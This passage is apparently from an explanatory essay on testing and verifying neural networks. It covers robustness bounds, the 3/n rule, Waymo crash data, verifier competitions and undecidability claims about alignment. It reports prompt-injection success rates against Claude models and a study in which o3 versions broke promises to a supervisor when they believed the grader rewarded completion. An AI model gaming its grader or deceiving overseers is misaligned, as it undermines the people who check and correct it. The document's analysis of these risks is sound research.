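Unlike defect density, a failure rate depends on the inputs as much as on the network. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (a published account of the model's tests) that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on a benchmark of such injections. By September the benchmark had grown from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the rate for the same model was 4.8% in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1. The September test also let filters pass some requests to an older model, though Anthropic found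 that this made little difference for the two models it checked.

### Errors close to almost every input

For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that even a very accurate network has errors close to most inputs. Let p be the network's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, and d the number of dimensions. Then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error satisfies

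```
average distance ≤ C × Φ⁻¹(p) / √d
```

Here C is a constant, about 1 in the paper's plots, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions, the bound is as follows.

| Error rate | Average distance to the nearest error, at most about |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
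| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.41 |

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so all of these distances are short. From the first row to the third, errors become 100,000 times rarer, but the distance little more than doubles. A network with two hidden layers also made no mistakes in 20 million samples, yet its errors were 0.18 away on average.

The proof relies on an old theorem about which set of a given size is farthest from everything else. On a sphere, that set is a cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in d dimensions has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so in 500 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, close to most of the other points.

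The theorem holds for any network that makes some errors on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, however the network is built or trained. It does not apply to a perfect network, which is possible on this problem. The ellipsoid network got all 500 values right when it had unlimited training points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that, after training on a modest amount of data, makes almost no errors on the spheres even under attack.

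Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For the MNIST handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times as far away at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial inputs by itself.

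### Why a smooth fit needs a large network

Percival expected twice the code to contain twice the bugs. For networks there is a theorem that points the other way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. When the constant is small, no slight change to an input can turn a confident answer into its opposite. Suppose a function f has p adjustable parameters (this p is no longer the accuracy) and fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow:

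```
if    average squared error on the examples ≤ σ² − ε
then  Lip(f) ≥ about (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)
```

σ² is the noise in the labels, ε is how far the fit goes below it, and "about" hides constants and logarithms. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters. Keeping the Lipschitz constant small at the same time takes about nd, which is d times as many.

When the input dimension d is high, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. The chance that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), and the chance that at least one of N such functions does is at most N times that. A network with p parameters offers roughly e^p different functions, so finding one that fits requires p to be at least nd/L², which means L must be at least √(nd/p).

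Bubeck and Sellke make three assumptions: the labels contain some noise, the parameters are not astronomically large and change the function smoothly, and the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, meaning that smooth functions of the inputs stay close to their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the third assumption and concludes that about n parameters may then be enough. Later work, reviewed in *Does Order Matter* (2026), extends the law to the error measures used for classification.

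Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that applying the law to real images takes some guesswork. If the digits in MNIST's 60,000 images vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, a smooth fit needs one to ten million parameters. This roughly matches earlier experiments, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robustly trained networks of 2021 had. That figure assumes the photographs vary in a couple of thousand independent ways. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size that some of those networks had already reached without becoming robust.

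The law gives the minimum size for a smooth network, but reaching that size doesn't guarantee smoothness, because training still has to find the smooth solution. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the errors of a network with 29 million parameters were about as close to typical inputs as those of much simpler networks with the same error rate.

The two theorems are compatible. On 500-dimensional spheres, isoperimetry implies that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 differs from its average by 1 or more on at most about one point in 10¹⁰⁸. For an error rate that low, the sphere bound allows a comfortable distance of about 1 to the nearest error. A smooth network would therefore be robust because it made almost no errors, and large size makes such a network possible.

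### Larger models and longer reasoning

Size helps less reliably in practice. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters to sort texts into two classes, then attacked them. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When the task was to detect spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer.

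Howe and colleagues then trained the models on adversarial inputs. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example required more computing. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker gained at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest, as an extrapolation from fairly small models, that it could eventually disappear.

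Later studies have mostly found the same unevenness.

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three networks that score other models' answers. The middle one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool, and one attack worked better the larger the network was.
- In *FLUKE* (2025), which altered the wording of mathematical problems, spelling mistakes hurt a model with 405 billion parameters much less than one with 8 billion (2% against 10% on its scale of fragility). Adding negation hurt them almost equally, at 18% and 22%.
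- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 language models prompts in which some of the worked examples were corrupt. Larger models withstood more corruption, but only among models that could do the task properly in the first place.

Image classifiers show the most regular trend. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks fell by 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. However, this figure is an average over changes such as random noise, geometric masks and standard sets of corrupted pictures. These are more like accidental damage to an image than the work of an attacker who searches for the network's weak points. Gilmer's networks passed 20 million random tests, yet a search could still find inputs they misclassified.

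Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has given better results against attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against any of the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem that came with planted text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it browsed a website that contained hostile instructions. As the models used more compute to reason, the attacks' success rate often fell to nearly zero.

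More reasoning did not help in the same way with requests for harmful advice. Attackers kept finding phrasings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and human raters often disagreed about whether it did. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who decides better with more time but still needs a clear law. Software without a written specification similarly lacks a clear standard for deciding what counts as a failure.

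Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but found that it makes them consistently less robust if attackers can access the reasoning. Each extra step then gives attackers another place to interfere, which enlarges what software security calls the attack surface.

In current models, neither reasoning first nor greater capability consistently lowers the failure rate. In July 2026, prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7% of attempts when it reasoned first and 17% when it did not, but in web browsing they succeeded in 32% of attempts with reasoning and 18% without. In September's coding tests, the success rate was 9.26% against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5, the less capable model. Anthropic added a correction after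 Gray Swan, the security company that ran the coding tests, discovered that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the newer Claude models reason.

### Three divided by n

Suppose testers try a network n times and it never fails. If its failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − r)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives

```
(1 − r)^n = 0.05,   so   r ≈ 3/n
```

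If a network passes n random tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. The 20 million samples on the spheres produced no errors, which bounds the error rate at 1.5 in 10 million. This is slightly weaker than the "less than 1 in 10 million" that Gilmer and colleagues state.

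The rule requires independent trials, which tests of AI models seldom provide. With all its safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 resisted every prompt injection in a web-browsing test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Counting all 1,290 attempts as trials gives a bound of 0.23%, but attempts within a scenario resemble one another. In a companion test, where models operated a computer's graphical interface without those safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. Counting scenarios as the trials is safer and gives a bound of 3/129, or 2.3%, ten times the first figure.

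The trials also have to resemble real use, so the rule gives no protection against an attacker who chooses inputs the testers did not try.

Testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, even in favorable conditions. Two 1993 papers argued this about ordinary software, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London. The usual target for the most critical systems in airliners is one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli added that engineers cannot avoid this testing by running several independently written programs together, because confirming that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

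Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is then one half. To be nearly certain that the system will survive the next ten hours, the observer needs to have seen it run without failing for far longer than ten hours.

Evidence from outside the tests can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that high confidence in a self-driving car before road tests begin could reduce the required test distance to a feasible level. That confidence could come from an analysis of the design, for example, but a trained neural network gives engineers less to analyse because nobody wrote its rules.

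### Waymo's 271 million miles

Self-driving cars are the best real test of these limits, because the human failure rate is known and the miles driven are recorded. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. The 3/n rule gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. If the fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing that it was better would take about 5 billion miles, during which it would cause about 43 deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeated the calculation with several other statistical methods and found that all of them required "prohibitively high" mileages.

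By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the first of those distances. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

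Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over this distance, and Waymo had three. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count is 8.8, still 85% fewer than for human drivers. This is very strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on these streets.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a firm comparison. Waymo's table counts deaths together with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If Waymo has reduced deaths as much as serious injuries, a billion miles would probably be enough to show it. If the improvement were only 20%, showing it would take the fleet more than 20 years at its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, and Waymo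 would have replaced the software many times by then.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, but the reduction was smaller. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. Austin was an exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to 2026 and cover 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

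These rates hold only under the conditions in which Waymo drove. Its cars keep to city roads that it has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human figures leave out freeways. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets would reveal little about whether the cars tend to misread, say, a stretch of freeway closed for construction.

Several cars could also make such a mistake in the same place, because they run the same software and would meet the same unusual situation. The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent, but a situation that causes one car to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too. A thousand cars that drive a mile each therefore provide less evidence than the rule implies.

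### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Driving tests record only whether something went wrong, but tests of a language model can also show how likely a harmful answer was. The model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Testers who can see or estimate the model's probabilities can tell a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if both produced harmless answers in the test.

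Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen when far more people use the model. They estimate the probability for every query in a small sample, measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extend the curve. This is similar to extending the K/t rule for software, but it uses near misses as well as failures. In their experiments, it predicted fairly well how many queries would cross a danger threshold that none of the test queries had crossed. The predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The log-normal distribution, a familiar alternative, underestimated the most extreme probabilities only moderately, but as a result it severely underestimated how many queries would be dangerous.

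*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a cheaper way to estimate the probability for each query and applies it to a similar forecast. If a fraction q of queries is above the danger threshold, the chance of meeting at least one of them among n is

```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

If q is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including a dangerous one, while a million queries from the public will almost certainly include at least one. A model can therefore show no failures in a trial and still fail in its first week of use.

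Both methods assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A sample of non-malicious messages to OpenSSL's heartbeat routine would have contained no near misses, so any curve fitted to it would have predicted that the server would stay safe indefinitely.

### Failures with a common cause

Engineers distinguish *random* failures, which are scattered over the inputs by chance, from *systematic* failures, which happen whenever some condition holds. Testing a larger sample gives a better estimate of the random failure rate, but tests reveal a systematic failure only if its condition occurs during testing.

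A trained model can fail systematically because of a goal it has learned. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

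Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

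| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less during training when the documents set users against developers without mentioning the grader, so the later models had not simply become more likely to follow whatever they had read. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to cheat on tests. Its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

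These results show that reinforcement learning can produce the tendency as a side effect, which is hard to reconcile with the view that failures are leftover mistakes that further training gradually removes. However, the models were unfinished, researchers had planted beliefs in them, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The results don't establish how often a released model would act this way.

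Such a model is also hard to correct. If developers punish the bad behaviour they catch, the model may only learn more precisely what the grader rewards in that kind of situation. Its failure rate in tests then falls, but its ungraded behaviour may stay the same. Pérez-Acle's programs that outwaited the checker posed a simple version of this problem.

The 3/n rule does not help here because the failures depend on a condition that the tests hold fixed. A tester who gave the late version of o3 this task only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded would measure a failure rate of 9%. Ten thousand more trials would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the 87% failure rate under the other condition.

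## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Testing can miss a failure if testers never vary the condition that triggers it, whereas a proof would cover it. Whether such a proof is possible for a neural network depends on how the network is run. A single pass through fixed weights is a finite calculation. A method that has to work for every possible network faces a much harder problem. A model that runs in a loop with tools and unlimited memory can carry out any computation, and people often cite theorems about such systems when arguing about a single pass.

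### One network and a limited input

A network with fixed weights, finite precision and a limited input computes a finite function. Every run ends, so the halting problem does not arise. In principle, someone could write the function out as a table with one row per input and read through it to determine whether any precisely stated property holds. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of this table as 2^L rows for an input of L bits.

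The table is far too long to use. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 forms. Even a network with five 32-bit numbers as input has about 10^48 possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10^31 years.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only send prompts and read answers may have to try every possible prompt, because any untested one could be the bad one. A verifier that can read the weights may do much better. Melo and colleagues describe a network that outputs a confidence score for whether a picture shows a cat. If the network's last step clips the score to between 0 and 1, a one-line proof shows that the output stays in that range for every possible picture.

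### Why the general problem is hard

Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If a verifier fixes which units pass their numbers on, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a standard method quickly finds whether any input that produces this pattern breaks the rule. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

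In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

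The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the kind called 3-SAT lists clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them at once. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, one way to do the translation is this:

```
for the clause "a or b or not c":   u = ReLU(c − a − b)
for the variable a:                 t = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)
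first output:                       y₁ = 1 − (sum of all the u's)
second output:                      y₂ = sum of all the t's
```

This clause is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. Those values make u equal to 1, and every other choice of zeros and ones makes it 0. The network also accepts fractions, so the second line penalises them with t, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with values between 0 and 1 therefore gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when it solves the puzzle. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether such an input exists could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The network needs one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, so a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700.

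This hardness result is about the worst case, and people do not train networks to encode hard puzzles. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result that verification stays hard in the worst case even with random noise added to a network's parameters, so the hard cases do not depend on perfectly tuned weights. Trained weights are not noisy encodings of puzzles either, so the difficulty of verifying them has to be measured.

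The worst case is much worse for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads a text of any length and accepts or rejects it. Each position in the text takes information from exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which under standard assumptions means it takes at least doubly exponential time, growing like 2^(2^N).

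The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can check. Suppose a text consists of numbered cells, each holding a symbol, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#. A small transformer can check that the numbers go up by one and that neighbouring symbols obey a set of rules. It can therefore check the record of a computation on a tape with exponentially many cells, and the shortest text it accepts may be doubly exponential in length (2^(2^N) has 309 digits when N = 10).

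No user can send a prompt that long. If the rule covers only prompts up to some practical length, anyone given a bad prompt can confirm that it is bad by running the model once, so the problem of finding one is in NP again. The question remains decidable even without a length limit. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, though the automaton may be too large to build.

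### What verifiers achieve

Practical verifiers avoid going through every pattern by calculating limits on what each unit can output. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the rule that its output y must never exceed 1.5:

```
a = ReLU(x),   b = ReLU(−x),   y = a + b
```

The verifier first considers a and b separately. Each can reach 1, so it estimates that y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the rule. It then splits the range at zero. When x is positive, b is 0, and when x is negative, a is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the rule for every x in the range. The best tools use sloping lines as limits, which fit more tightly, and they split units as well as inputs. The method fails when the number of splits grows faster than the computer can process them.

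An annual competition tests tools that try to prove properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers made with the coding agent Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108.

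The organisers set problems from a wide range of networks. These are some of them, and any one tool may not have solved every problem in a given row.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the right class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice, over ranges of five inputs |
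| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the label the same |

The winner's 94% does not predict success on networks in everyday use. People who propose problems tend to choose networks that current tools can barely handle, and several of them removed the easy cases. Designers shrank the vision transformers to two or three layers to make verification possible, and these networks label about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The 405-billion-parameter language model in the *FLUKE* study is more than five million times as large as either one.

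Many of the properties are also narrow. In one set of problems, the property is that an indoor robot's classifier gives the same output when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Broader properties require some small control networks to satisfy a safety condition throughout the range of states they operate in. Checking this is feasible partly because the networks take only two to six inputs.

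The sentence classifier is the closest thing in the competition to a chatbot. One version recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and another recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The problem's designers rephrased a sentence in many ways, converted every wording into numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the numbers, and the numbers for a new phrasing may fall outside it.

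Training a network to be easy to verify helps, at a price. Three of the six image classifiers of this kind in the competition show the price:

| Classifier | Change allowed per pixel | Correct on ordinary pictures | Proved correct despite changes | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
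| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider network was better at recognising pictures but harder to prove anything about. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports a similar trade-off for transformers. Forcing the whole model to have a small Lipschitz constant, so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, makes it less capable and yields guarantees too weak to justify the loss.

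Verifiers have defects too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from the competition's winner. The tool Agate had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A subtler problem is that many tools reason about exact numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them, so an input very close to a boundary can obey the rule in theory and break it in practice. A long-term aim of the competition is to require each tool to supply a proof that others can check. *TorchLean* (2026) works toward this by defining networks inside the proof checker Lean, so that the proof and the program that runs refer to the same network.

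Lean proofs about transformers have so far concerned very simple ones. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves theorems about how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute a given function of true-or-false inputs. Attention heads are the parts that let a model relate one position to another. The theorems establish what an architecture can compute, not how any trained model behaves.

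### Models that run in a loop

A chatbot's answer is also a finite calculation, because the software cuts it off after a fixed number of tokens. Melo and colleagues observe that this guarantee no longer holds when another program calls the model repeatedly, as an AI agent does. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), networks only four units wide are Turing-complete when they run repeatedly, meaning they can run any program. This requires either numbers of unlimited precision or a memory that can keep growing.

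Rice's theorem applies to families of programs, not to a single model. If an agent with unlimited memory carries out whatever program a user sends, its possible prompts form such a family, and no algorithm can sort all of them into those that lead to a forbidden action and those that do not. We can still answer whether any prompt makes this agent perform the action. The answer is yes, because a user can send a program whose first line performs it. Undecidability is therefore a more serious obstacle to filtering every prompt correctly than to finding out whether this agent is safe.

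### From undecidability to alignment

Several papers use these results to argue that nobody can verify the *alignment* of an AI system, meaning that it does what people intend or value. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, summarises their result as showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about harm, as in the two-line program that runs M and then performs a forbidden action. It assumes that the system can run any program and that the algorithm must be right about all of them, so it doesn't show that the harm done by one given system is unknowable. It also doesn't show that superintelligence cannot be contained, because a sandbox can block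 an action that nobody could predict.

Melo and colleagues rely on the same theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They stress that the theorem only rules out a verifier that can judge an arbitrary AI, so they argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties and make sure that every run ends. The 2025 version of their paper, in *Scientific Reports*, is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

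Questions about all inputs can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, so the inputs must be limited too, as they are in the feed-forward networks that Melo and colleagues use as their example. They also warn that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

Melo and colleagues answer the objection that real computers have finite memory by saying that examining one computer would take a much bigger one, which would need a bigger one still. This is true of methods that have to visit every state, but a proof can avoid doing so. For example, the seL4 kernel has far more states than anyone could visit, yet ordinary computers check the proof about it.

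The results in other papers depend on requiring a guarantee for every possible input. According to Großmann, Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has an alignment property over its full range of inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. Both are again results about classes of systems. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. This result applies to a single model if the examiner sees only its answers, but not to proofs that start from the weights, like the 1,982 that α,β-CROWN found.

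*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claims, including that verifying safety is *coNP-complete*. This complements the result by Katz and colleagues, which is about finding a violation rather than showing that none exists. Yao's result assumes that systems are expressive enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means safe on every input. A developer who only needs a failure rate below one in 1,000 on typical inputs can use the 3/n rule instead, which takes 3,000 trials however complicated the network is. Großmann restates Yao's result more cautiously, as holding in certain settings and for a stringent safety requirement.

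Yao also argues that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, and compares finding one to hitting an infinitely thin target. But engineers routinely build systems that belong to sets of measure zero. For example, networks that completely ignore their third input have measure zero among networks with real-valued weights, and anyone can make one by setting a few weights to zero. Yao also concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, because safety engineering requires a full list of ways to fail and people use AI only where they cannot write one. The collision-avoidance networks, which advise aircraft which way to turn, are a counterexample. Researchers have written down ten properties for them and checked these with verifiers.

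The remaining assumption is that the system rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though possibly infeasible to establish. In reply to Melo and colleagues, he argues that this does not help with a system that keeps changing, because a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration the system might turn into, and no algorithm can provide that. He then proves that, for certain kinds of update, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next update will preserve a safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

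The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Consider this rule and this way of updating:

```
rule:     for every n, the system's output is at least n
update:   if the output for 0 is even, add 2 to every output
          otherwise, replace every output with 0
```

The update satisfies the theorem's conditions. In particular, it breaks some safe systems, such as the one that outputs n + 1. But a system that initially outputs n will output n + 2t after t updates. Its output for 0 is always even, so the harmful branch never runs and the rule holds forever. This short argument proves that the system stays safe even though it never stops changing. The proof is possible even though no algorithm can predict the update's effect on every system. A self-modifying AI would be far harder to reason about, and if its updates were unrestricted, there might be no proof that it stays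 safe.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to supervision. He argues that a supervisor good enough to audit a general AI must also be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor, without end. His argument overlooks proof-carrying code, where a small checker without exploitable bugs can reject a false proof from a far more capable author.

He also proves that for any finite set of test inputs, a system can pass the test and misbehave on every other input. The proof assumes that the system's designer knows the test inputs in advance. Testers who pick inputs at random after the system is designed will almost certainly catch such a system, but they would still miss one that misbehaves only on very rare inputs.

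Gumbau Mezquita says that Agarwal's analysis also leaves the real obstacle in place, because the difficulty comes from a system's expressiveness, not from too few samples. By Großmann's account, half of Agarwal's paper already concerns exact verification, so Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita disagree less than this criticism suggests. Großmann doubts that anyone can solve alignment, but notes that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Pérez-Acle likewise says that his theorems about gatekeepers give no probability of harm and do not show that deployed agents fail. Together these papers give good reason to doubt that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying AI systems, but almost no evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

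### Something to check

All these theorems take the property to be verified as given. Melo and colleagues assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is aligned. Yao assumes a function that assigns each output an amount of harm. But Yao also argues, at the start of the paper, that nobody can write down the rules of safe behaviour, and that nobody can supply good training examples without those rules. The second claim is doubtful, since people label pictures of cats correctly without being able to define a cat. But if the first claim is right, the difficulty of verification hardly matters, because there is no harm function to verify against.

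If a machine could instantly settle any precisely stated question about a network, it could check the ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks in seconds. A company with a language model would have trouble deciding what to ask. It could ask whether the output is ever longer than 500 tokens, which is precise and easy, but "the model never causes harm" is not a statement about inputs and outputs.

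A more concrete rule would be that no prompt can make the model output a certain recipe for a poison. The model very likely breaks this rule, because a user can paste the recipe into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. That tells the user nothing new, so the rule needs an exception for text already in the prompt. It also needs to cover paraphrases, translations and recipes that differ in one harmless ingredient. Großmann cites work showing that people can combine individually safe responses to obtain harmful information, so the rule must cover those responses too.

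Whether an output is harmful can also depend on facts the network has no access to. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. If a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same advice becomes dangerous, although the prompt, the answer and the weights are unchanged. A specification that covered this would need an accurate description of the world as well as of the model. Großmann adds that people disagree about which outcomes they want, and that their views change, partly under the influence of AI systems.

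This is the same problem as in the hospital example, where nobody wrote the access policy into the program, but on a much larger scale. It is less severe for narrow rules. Großmann accepts that developers can state some targets explicitly, for example by limiting an agent to a list of approved actions, and a verifier could in principle check a network against such a rule. Developers can also define "harmful" precisely as a high score from a second network trained on examples. Whether the first network can produce harmful output then has an exact answer, but a proof would guarantee only that it never produces output the second network scores as harmful, even where those scores are wrong.

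## Whether trained networks can be made reliably safe

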